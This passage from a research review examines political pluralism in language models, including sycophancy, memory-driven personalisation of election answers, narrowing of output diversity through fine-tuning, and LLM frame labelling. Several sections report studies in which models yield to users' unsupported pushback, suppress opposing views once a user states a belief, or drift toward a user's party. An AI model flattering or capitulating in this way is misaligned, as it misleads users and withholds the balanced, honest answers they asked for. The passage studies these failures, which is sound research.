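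Larger models may follow such descriptions better, and the researchers measured which stance a model gave the highest probability, not what it would write. Still, a user who asks for a Republican's answer about guns may get a less Republican answer than expected. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans before training, and training improved the match for both but roughly doubled the gap.

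### How following the user narrows the answer

The main objection to this view is that if a model adapts to its users, it will show each of them less of the disagreement. Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or balanced.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, trace sycophancy to how developers train assistants. In a noticeable share of comparisons, human raters prefer well-written agreement to correct disagreement. A reward model trained on their ratings to score responses learns the same preference. If responses that endorse a user's belief score higher on average than those that don't, further training makes endorsement more common.

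The resulting loss of range can escape an audit that looks only at averages. Let *v* be the view a user expresses, P(v) the share of users who express it, and P(y | x, v) the probability that such a user gets answer *y* to question *x*. Across all users, the probability of the answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(v) · P(y | x, v),

where the sum runs over the views. Suppose half of users tell a model that they favour stricter gun laws, half tell it that they favour broad gun rights, and the model agrees with everyone. Its answers are evenly balanced overall, yet every user hears only their own side. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that measures of pluralism usually describe the overall distribution, P(y | x), although each person encounters only P(y | x, v).

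Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, tested what happens to coverage when a user reveals a belief. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their evaluation method, PluralEval, has three steps:

1. Split each comment into "atomic" opinions that make a single claim.
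2. Group the opinions that make the same point, and summarise each group as one viewpoint.
3. Have an LLM judge check which of these viewpoints a model's response contains.

A comment might argue that waiting periods give people in crisis time to reconsider and that a week's delay doesn't burden hunters. PluralEval would treat these as two opinions, so its reference set probably captures more of people's reasons than OvertonBench's votes do and comes closer to a set of framings.

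Mundada and colleagues asked models for several different opinions in one response, with and without a statement of what the user believed. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed the user's belief, and the models suppressed opposing views in particular. This weakens the defence that the models were only doing what the user wanted, because the user had asked for a range of opinions and did not withdraw that request by mentioning their own.

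The belief also distorted the models' judgement of public opinion. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two viewpoints from a forum where people ask strangers to judge their personal disputes. It chose correctly 77.4 percent of the time without a stated belief and 71.2 percent with one. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the belief removed nearly a quarter of the model's advantage over chance.

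The judge used to score coverage agreed with human raters on 80 percent of 100 pairs. Most of its errors were lenient, accepting opinions on the same topic that made a slightly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models alike, so comparisons between them still hold. But it could hide part of the loss if the judge mistakes a related opinion for one that has disappeared. Reddit's users also don't represent the general public.

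Models do not agree with everything. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models agreed with each of two opposite stances on the same topic. On cats and dogs, the rates were 100 and 95 percent. On the shape of the earth, they were 0 percent for flat and 100 percent for round. On vegetarianism, they were 85 percent for one stance and 0 for the other, although no fact settles that question. A model that agrees with only one side is not sycophantic in the simple sense, but it isn't presenting a range of views either.

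Training can also reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method did so on four datasets. One dataset contains personal disputes told from both sides, so a model that clears both narrators of blame is probably flattering one of them.

### When a chatbot remembers the user

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may adapt to a user's politics even when the question doesn't mention them. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy audited the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the midterm elections. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

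Participants first answered a survey about their politics, and the researchers did not share the answers with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) and were not given the memory setting.

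The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Two answers with memory off differed somewhat in slant. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

Most other features of the answers hardly changed. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. In an earlier version of the results, which Tameez (2026) quotes in Nieman Lab, answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

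The shift is small, and the Center describes its analysis as preliminary. The comparison may also miss some personalisation, because turning off ChatGPT's memory often leaves the model with access to a user's name and approximate location.

The researchers think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise, which is framing in Entman's sense. Two voters could ask where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on guns and get answers with the same sources and tone, one dwelling on school shootings and the other on self-defence. Neither voter would have asked for this emphasis, and neither would notice it without seeing the other's answer. The case for steerable pluralism rests on respect for the user's choice, so it gives little support to a framing that a system has inferred from old conversations.

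### Scoping, signalling and repair

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way for a model to engage with the user's view while keeping the disagreement visible. Suppose a user writes that gun violence is a policing problem and asks whether to support a licensing bill. The model should do three things:

- **Scoping:** mark any view it expresses as partial, for instance by explaining that it is judging the bill as a policing measure and that this is one of several ways to judge it.
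- **Signalling:** raise the tension with other reasonable views or with the evidence, for instance by mentioning that people concerned about suicide would ask different questions about the bill.
- **Repair:** change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence, a better argument or a value it had overlooked, and not because the user insists.

The stock phrase "I'm an AI" does not count as scoping, and "it depends" does not count as signalling. A model that followed the proposal could still answer the policing question first and at length, so the user might have only an extra sentence or two to read. The proposal fits a request for advice better than a request for a one-sided speech, because a user who asks for such a speech already knows it will favour one side.

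To measure the behaviour, the team defines a Pluralistic Repair Score. It looks at the set T of turns in which a user who has made a contested claim pushes back without offering new evidence or argument:

PRS = (1 / |T|) Σ Sₜ · Gₜ · Rₜ.

Sₜ is 1 if the model's reply contains scoping and 0 otherwise, and Gₜ is the equivalent score for signalling. Rₜ is 1 if the model holds its position with adequate justification or revises it for a good reason, 0.5 if the reasons are mixed, and 0 if it simply gives in.

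Suppose the user objects twice that suicide is beside the point. The first time, the model keeps its position, repeats that policing is only one way to look at the bill and explains why suicide matters. This reply scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The second time, the model apologises and endorses the bill, which scores 0. The conversation scores 0.5. Because the three elements are multiplied, a reply that lacks any of them scores 0. A model could still get full marks for mentioning a single rival view, so a high score doesn't imply wide coverage.

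Vishwarupe and colleagues tried the score on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 198 two-turn conversations, and on GPT-4o with 100 of them. The topics included health, money, civic life and work. In the second turn, the user always expressed displeasure or insisted, regardless of the model's first answer. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the replies.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
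|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions made for good reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Claude included scoping in 24.7 percent of its first replies but only 11.6 percent of its second replies, so it was less open about the limits of its answers when the user pressed harder.

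This last figure is hard to reconcile with the average score. Each conversation had one pushback, so under the formula the average cannot exceed 0.116, the share of second replies with scoping. The reported 0.21 may cover only some of the conversations, or the calculation may have departed from the formula. The rates in the first three rows don't depend on that calculation, but they also need careful reading. Coders had to choose "capitulation" whenever the basis for a revision was unclear, which would tend to overstate the capitulation rate, although the team describes its figure as a lower bound. The users also never offered a reason, so a principled revision was possible only if the model found one itself.

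The test was deliberately designed as a stress test, and neither model was current by the end of 2026. Its most useful result may be that both models did best on disputes about checkable facts and worst on interpersonal and professional questions, where they overwhelmingly gave in. Whether to treat gun violence as a health or a policing problem is closer to a question of values, so models may be least steady in disputes about framing.

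The score also depends on what the coder counts as a good reason. Suppose a gun owner describes how long the sheriff took to reach her farm during a break-in, and the model becomes more sympathetic to her objection to a waiting period. One coder might call this a principled response to relevant experience, while another, who accepts only published research, might call it giving in to an anecdote. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric written by academics will tend to favour academic standards of evidence. They suggest reporting the range of scores that reasonable coders would give, stating whose standards a score reflects, or choosing coders whose standards match those of the model's users.

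## Whether fine-tuning narrows the framings models offer

A user's stated belief can narrow a model's answer, but the model may lose framings earlier, when developers fine-tune it into an assistant. Researchers have reported for several years that fine-tuned models give less varied output than base models. People who cite this work often conflate the claim that repeated answers to the same question become more alike with the claim that a single answer contains fewer framings.

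Suppose a researcher asks a base model about gun policy four times, and each answer uses a different framing: health, crime, rights or culture. She then asks the assistant built from that model the same question four times, and every answer covers all four framings. The assistant's answers are nearly identical to one another, but a person who asks once sees four framings instead of one. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, distributional pluralism has fallen and Overton pluralism has risen.

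Entropy, which can measure the variety of frames in one answer, can also keep the two claims apart. Let *pᵢ* be the frame shares in answer *i*, let *p̄* be the average of these shares over *n* answers, and let KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. Then

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

The left side is the variety in all the answers pooled together. The first term on the right is the average variety within an answer, and the second is the variety between answers. When *e* is raised to the power of each term, the sum becomes a product of effective numbers:

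| Four answers about guns | Framings within an answer | Distinct kinds of answer | Framings overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One framing each, all different | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The same four framings in each | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Only crime in each | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Studies that compare whole answers with each other measure roughly what the middle column of numbers shows. The column before it is the relevant one for a user who asks only once.

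### How a reward concentrates the answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each answer *y* a score r(y), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that chases the score too hard can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. The starting model has often had some fine-tuning already, but the argument is easiest to follow if it is the base model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, and π(y) the probability after training. Training then tries to maximise

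J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the first formula gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales.

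The effect can be drastic. Suppose a base model frames guns as a crime issue 50 percent of the time, a rights issue 30 percent and a health issue 20 percent. Suppose also that the reward model slightly prefers the more common framings and that β is 0.25.

| Framing | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 0.92 |
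| Rights | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| Health | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

After training, the effective number of framings drops from 2.8 to 1.4. The chance of seeing the health framing at least once in ten answers falls from 89 percent for the base model to about 7 percent.

If all three rewards were equal, the shares would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for any β, because every base probability would be multiplied by the same factor and Z would cancel it. Differences in reward therefore cause the narrowing, and a weak penalty magnifies their effect. With β at 1 instead of 0.25, the rewards in the table would give shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

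Why would the rewards differ if the framings are equally good? One explanation is that raters prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and a rater who compares two sound answers about guns may lean towards the one that resembles what they have read before. Base probability is a rough measure of familiarity, because the base model learned it from what people write. Suppose every framing has the same quality, but raters add a bonus of α ln π₀(y) for familiarity. The final probability is then proportional to

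π₀(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the exponent is 3 and the shares become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common framing gains share because it was already common, although no rater thinks it is better. It is an open question how strongly familiarity affects ratings of political answers.

There is some evidence that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores correlated less closely with the average human rating among answers of similar quality than across the full set. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations weaken when the human averages barely differ. The finding also doesn't show that reward models give more familiar answers higher scores.

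The formula applies to whole answers, so *y* can also be an answer that covers all three framings. Suppose the base model writes such an answer 2 percent of the time, with the other probabilities reduced to make room, and raters give it a reward of 2. Its probability rises to about 67 percent. Repeated answers then become more alike because most of them cover all three framings. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the variety between answers while increasing the variety within them, and only evidence can show whether it has done so.

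### The first measurements

In an influential early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls, on guns and other topics, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probability that a model assigned to each option with the share of Americans who had chosen it.

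OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its similarity to moderates was 0.705, compared with 0.792 for OpenAI's base model davinci. AI21's tuned model, however, behaved much like the base models.

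These results support the claim that repeated answers become more alike, because if one option has a probability of 0.99, nearly every sample will pick it. The results can't support the claim about single answers, because a letter from A to D can't express a framing. The comparison between base and tuned models is also imprecise, because the companies published too little about how they trained these models for Santurkar and colleagues to be sure that every model labeled "base" was a base model.

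Robert Kirk and co-workers also studied the question in 2023, with summarisation among their tasks. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among outputs for the same input and across different inputs, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) recount in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Less variety across inputs means that a model may write about guns and immigration in much the same way. Kirk's team also found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, reduced variety less than reinforcement learning. These findings, too, concern differences between outputs.

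### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether the lost variety was worth having. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version Meta built from it. The questions were 434 short ones that could be answered yes or no, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and 50 open ones with several good answers, such as who is the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times.

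| Measure | Base, yes-or-no | Chat, yes-or-no | Base, open | Chat, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between repeated answers | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.21 | 4.78 | 3.08 | 4.94 |
| Average length | 37 | 412 | 149 | 552 |

The repeated answers became more alike, but also much longer and, according to GPT-4, much more helpful. Length alone doesn't explain the overlap, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the yes-or-no questions were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's and overlapped even more (0.45).

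The team then checked whether the chat answers had lost useful content. For the open questions, the team used GPT-4 to rate how fully a chat answer covered a base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content that the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and some were not answers at all, such as a block of computer data. The helpful base answers mostly contained points that the chat answer also made. On this evidence, much of the apparent loss was the removal of poor answers, and much of the rest came from combining the content of several short answers into one long one.

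GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", as a check for suppressed viewpoints. Most of the base model's answers argued for only one side. Most of the chat model's answers presented both, and they varied less from sample to sample. This result compares a base model directly with its own tuned version, and it contradicts the claim that fine-tuning makes single answers narrower, at least where the competing views are a yes and a no.

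That limit matters for framing because an answer that argues both sides from crime statistics alone would count as "both", even though it uses only one framing. Four answers from a base model might each give a different reason for saying yes or no, and a chat model's answer could leave out three of those reasons and still score higher. The open questions come closer to testing whether reasons are lost, but there were only 50, and many asked for advice.

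The sampling could also hide lost framings. A framing that appears in 5 percent of base answers has a 77 percent chance of being absent from any five samples, so the comparison would usually miss its disappearance. GPT-4 judged both usefulness and coverage. If it favors the same kinds of answers as post-training, it might mark an unusual framing as unhelpful and count its loss as an improvement. Lake and colleagues warn against taking their results as proof that aligned models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

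Their other experiment supports the idea that training mostly selects among answers the base model could already give. They prompted base models with examples of an assistant's answers and a summary of the answer they wanted, without changing the models' parameters. On the open questions, the closest of five Llama 2 base answers then overlapped with a chat answer by 0.33 on average, almost as much as chat answers overlapped with each other (0.34). This fits the formula above, which only reweights existing probabilities and so can't produce an answer the base model would never give.

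### Separating errors from real narrowing

Karouzos and his co-authors could better test the quality-control explanation because Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage of its training. All the versions they tested have about 7 billion parameters and were trained from the same base model. "Think" first learned from reasoning examples written by two other models. "Instruct" started from the first stage of Think and then learned from a broader set of examples. "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 outputs and measured the average distance in meaning between them. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's figure.

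| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Preference optimisation trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and the version used here aims at the same optimum as the formula. Yet Think lost most of its variety earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when it was imitating two similar teachers and had no reward to maximise. The reward mechanism is therefore only part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning alone reduced variety only a little, but the RL-Zero variants solved just 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

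On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues removed the wrong outputs and measured the variety that remained. If post-training had only eliminated errors, the correct outputs should have stayed as varied as before. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the drop in variety remained among correct outputs. The figure was 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and 38 percent and less than 10 percent on two programming tests. Eliminating errors therefore explains nearly all of the drop on one programming test but little of it on following instructions.

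Nobody can repeat that calculation for gun policy, because there is no answer key for identifying and discarding errors. The nearest task used prompts from PRISM, the collection that also supplied OvertonBench's everyday questions. On those prompts, Think had lost 78 percent of the base model's variety by the end of its training, but the measure can't distinguish 16 answers that all discuss crime from 16 answers that all discuss the same five framings. Karouzos and his co-authors similarly say that they can detect narrowing but not which perspectives disappear. Another of their measures counts contradictions between outputs. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. That suggests Instruct converged on positions as well as wording, although Think's contradictions could be incoherence rather than a range of views.

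### Similarity across models

If different companies' assistants also give the same answers, switching products won't restore the missing framings. Jiang and her co-authors took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model, with main results for 25 models. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to write a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

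Jiang and colleagues found evidence that repeated answers are alike, but their study included no base models for comparison, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the similarity. They leave open whether it comes from the original training text, from alignment or from models learning from each other's output.

Even the degree of similarity is disputed. The study compared its scores with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. They obtained some of the original answers and compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent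 scored above 0.8. An answer about guns and suicide and another about guns and smuggling might therefore score as near-duplicates.

A real effect remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that a chatbot had written most of them. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that favour this comparison may be reproducing a human habit.

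Their own test of 15 newer models also shows why the two claims need separate measurements. Of 750 metaphors about time, 81 percent used a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 overall, but only 1.9 among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor. Another 132 responses offered a menu of several metaphors, and five models produced most of these menus. Much of the variety was within individual answers, where a user who asked once could see it, and little of it was between answers.

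### Which views become rarer

A set of responses can seem to cover the full range of views even when most readers see the same few. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared human reviews of 100 books, taken from the website Goodreads, with reviews by five models. They grouped sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book into "aspects", such as a complaint about how long the author takes to write. They then described each review by its mix of aspects and sorted the mixes into five "perspectives" per book.

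When the researchers simply asked for a review, the models' reviews of a book together touched on between 41 and 73 percent of the aspects. Google's Gemini 2.5 reached 98 percent when they asked it to write as a different invented person each time. But the rare aspects turned up less often than in human reviews, and the combinations of aspects were much less varied. The models' reviews covered only 29 to 52 percent of the perspectives, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 98 percent for a separate set of human reviews. Gemini covered 34 percent even when it wrote as invented reviewers.

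On guns, the equivalent would be 100 essays that nearly all argue mainly from crime and rights, with hunting, suicide and smuggling each mentioned in at least one. Someone who read a single essay probably wouldn't find every framing, though an auditor who pooled all 100 would.

Majer and colleagues compared models with people, not with base models, so their results don't show that fine-tuning caused the gap. They found about 150,000 Goodreads reviews in a text collection used to train the Olmo models they tested, which suggests that those models' training data included a wide range of opinions. Their evidence concerns repeated answers, so it doesn't show that one model-written review contains fewer aspects than one human review.

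The clearest evidence about what fine-tuning removes comes from climate policy. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares base models from eight families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, with their tuned versions. The researchers asked the models to name the best, most efficient, most promising or recommended solution to climate change in one sentence. They used 64 wordings of the request and drew 50 answers to each. GPT-5-mini extracted the key terms, which the researchers sorted into 48 topics with almost 90% accuracy.

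After post-training, renewable energy and energy efficiency appeared more often in models' answers, while social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power appeared less often. One answer from the base version of Google's Gemma 2 called for a transformation of society and described the crisis as a problem of economic justice. The tuned version's answer recommended renewable energy and carbon capture. These topics are remedies in Entman's sense, and the two answers also diagnose the problem differently, so some of the change is in framing.

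Peter's team reports that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this figure is a ratio of odds. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20 percent of its answers, its odds would be 0.25. Multiplying them by 45, the ratio behind that figure, gives odds of about 11, or 92 percent of answers, which is between four and five times as often. The figure also compares large tuned models with small base models, so it mixes the effects of size and training. The comparison between versions of similar size reduces this problem and shows a change in the same direction.

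A second test, on poverty and homelessness, found that large tuned models mentioned job retraining and universal basic income more than the base models did, and mentioned reform of landlordship and pensions less. Basic income is not a moderate proposal, so post-training doesn't simply favour moderate remedies. The losses are not always permanent. Four newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the earlier tuned models had, though they mentioned alternative economic systems even less.

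Peter and colleagues provide good evidence that repeated answers converge, and they identify which content becomes more common and which becomes less common. Their evidence on single answers is weaker, because asking for the best solution in one sentence forces a choice. A tuned model that leaves economic reform out of that sentence might discuss it in a longer reply. Part of the contrast between base and tuned models may also come from a slight difference in the prompts, since base models had to continue a sentence while tuned models received an instruction.

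To test framing directly, researchers could have a base model and its tuned version each answer the gun question at length many times, then apply the Policy Frames Codebook to every answer. They could then measure the variety of frames within answers and between answers separately. The test would have to use open models, because the companies behind the most widely used assistants don't release the base versions.

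## How well models can identify distinct framings

Comparing how a base model and its tuned version frame the gun question would require labeling thousands of answers. Hiring people to do this would be expensive, so another language model would probably label them.

All four views of a good answer depend on the ability to identify distinct framings. A model can't cover a list of frames on gun control if it treats suicide and smuggling as one consideration. An auditor who starts from a survey has to match passages with the views people hold, and an auditor who compares two sides has to notice a framing that neither side uses. A user who asks for the health framing will get a poor answer if the model takes "health" to mean "in favour of gun control".

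Identifying framings involves two tasks. In frame detection, a coder has a list of frames and decides which ones a text uses. In frame discovery, the coder has only the texts and must work out which framings people use, including ones nobody has listed.

### Assigning frames from a list

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested both tasks on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. They collected 3,314 articles and removed those that mentioned the disease only in passing. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the rest and wrote a codebook of seven frames, describing each by Entman's four functions. They independently marked the frames in 100 articles, discussed their disagreements and coded the articles again. The researchers then gave language models the codebook in a prompt, had them label the same articles, and scored the models' labels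 against the first author's final labels.

The scores use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of articles on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share one would expect by chance. The correction matters because most frames are rare. If a frame appears in 10 of 100 articles, a coder who never marks it agrees with the reference 90 percent of the time, but has a kappa of 0.

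| Frame | People, before discussion | People, after discussion | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Human-interest stories | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Public health failure | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Global relations | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Broader health issues | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
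| Preparedness and surveillance | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Claude, the best model in the test, did slightly better than the two people did before they talked and much worse than they did afterwards. The comparison is loose because the human figures measure agreement between the two people, while Claude's figure measures agreement with one person's final labels. Those labels also reflect a discussion that Claude took no part in.

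Claude's lowest score was for preparedness, a frame that includes both calls for aggressive action and resistance to it. People also struggled with that frame at first, but they agreed fairly well on sexual stigma from the start, and Claude did not. Its two highest scores were for frames that appeared in only 12 and 9 of the 100 articles, so a few different labels would have changed those scores noticeably.

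Discussion helped the people more than anything the researchers tried helped the models. Training Meta's small Llama 3.1 model on 400 labelled articles raised its average kappa from 0.46 to 0.48, and feedback on its labels made little difference. Kunjar and colleagues also describe an earlier test on headlines about gun violence, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled with nuanced or emotional headlines. Smaller models trained for the task often did better.

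### Which human standard to use

In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) set a model the harder task of choosing one of fourteen named frames for each immigration article in the Media Frames Corpus. They used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which a media researcher can run on a single graphics card. They tried instructions alone, instructions with five examples, and a structured prompt in which the model had to summarise the article, name at least two possible frames and explain why one fitted best before choosing.

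On 700 articles divided equally among the frames, the model matched the corpus label 28 percent of the time with either simpler prompt and 36 percent with the structured one. Random guessing would give 7 percent. On another 700 articles with the corpus's usual mix of frames, accuracy rose to 40, 41 and 42 percent with the three prompts, largely because a few common frames make up much of that mix. Many errors involved neighbouring frames. For example, the model labelled 17 of the 50 policy articles as political.

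These scores are low, but people did no better on a small selection of the articles. The team asked ten people familiar with analysing news to label ten articles each, and they matched the corpus label in only 32 of 100 choices. They appear to have matched the model's label 36 times, judging by how often they skipped a question meant for those who disagreed with it. The team deliberately included five articles on which the model contradicted the corpus, so neither figure represents the whole corpus. Two labels seem defensible for an article about a GPS device for helping migrants cross the US border safely. The model and some annotators chose legality, while another annotator chose morality because the device could help migrants in an emergency.

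After choosing a frame, the annotators read the model's reasoning and rated how much sense it made, giving it an average of about 3.9 out of 5. On some articles, those who had disagreed with the model were willing to switch to its frame. An auditor should therefore collect people's labels before showing them a model's explanation, or the labels may partly reflect how persuasive the explanation is.

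Newer models seem to match people on simpler coding tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 classification tasks from political science with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers also labelled the same texts without discussing them. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models tended to disagree among themselves on the same texts as the researchers did. Each task was a yes-or-no question about one concept, which is easier than choosing among fourteen frames, although one of the concepts, the treatment of climate change as a security matter, is close to a frame.

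This fits the mpox results, where Claude roughly matched people who had not yet discussed their labels. Nakamura and colleagues also found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement, both among people and between people and models, so some of what coders settle in discussion can go into the written rules. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), two people labelled 153 items of measles coverage with categories such as blame and reassurance, with a kappa of only 0.48. A third person then resolved the disagreements by applying the codebook's rules consistently, and a model matched the resulting labels with a kappa of 0.89.

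### Labelling too much

Agreement scores can hide a model's tendency to find too many frames. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, Sobhy (2026) had three models label French headlines for devices such as loaded vocabulary and threat framing, then compared the models' consensus with two people's labels. The models caught 86 percent of the headlines that the people had marked as threatening, but the people had marked only 42 percent of those the models flagged.

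Arora, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News*, let the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral assign several frames to each article in the Media Frames Corpus. It found 62 percent of the human labels, and 42 percent of its own labels were correct. If an answer about guns contained three of the fourteen frames, a coder with Mistral's error rates would find about 1.9 of them but report about 4.4 frames in total, so the answer would appear to cover 32 percent of the frames instead of 21. The actual overestimate is probably smaller, because Arora and colleagues kept at most three human labels per article and counted any other frame Mistral assigned as an error.

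Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label each text and asking people to review only the texts on which the models disagree. That would save an auditor a lot of reading. But Sobhy warns that models with overlapping training data can make the same error, and nobody would review a text that every model had mislabelled in the same way.

### Discovering frames nobody has listed

Ajjour, Alshomary and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Frames in Argumentation*, proposed finding frames by grouping arguments. They define a frame as a set of arguments that share an aspect of the topic, such as its cost. They collected 12,326 arguments on 465 topics from Debatepedia, a site that lists arguments for and against policies. To check their results, they used 1,623 frames taken from the site's own labels. The published dataset, *Webis-Argument-Framing-19* (2019), has separate fields for topic,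 stance and frame.

Keeping the three apart is the hard part for software. Here is how four arguments differ:

| Argument | Topic | Stance | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state should license gun owners because detectives could trace weapons | Guns | For | Crime |
| The state should not license gun owners because criminals would ignore the law | Guns | Against | Crime |
| The state should license gun owners because gunshot wounds are expensive to treat | Guns | For | Economics |
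| The state should legalise marijuana because it could tax the sales | Marijuana | For | Economics |

A program that compares words would group the three gun arguments together because they share most of their words. If it divided them further, it might separate the arguments for licensing from the argument against it. Grouping by frame would instead pair the two crime arguments, and pair the argument about the cost of gunshot wounds with the one about the tax on marijuana.

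Ajjour and colleagues therefore used three steps:

1. Group the arguments by topic.
2. Remove the words that are typical of each topic.
3. Group what remains into frames.

To find a topic's typical words, they multiplied a word's frequency by

idf(v) = (number of topic groups) / (number of topic groups that contain the word v).

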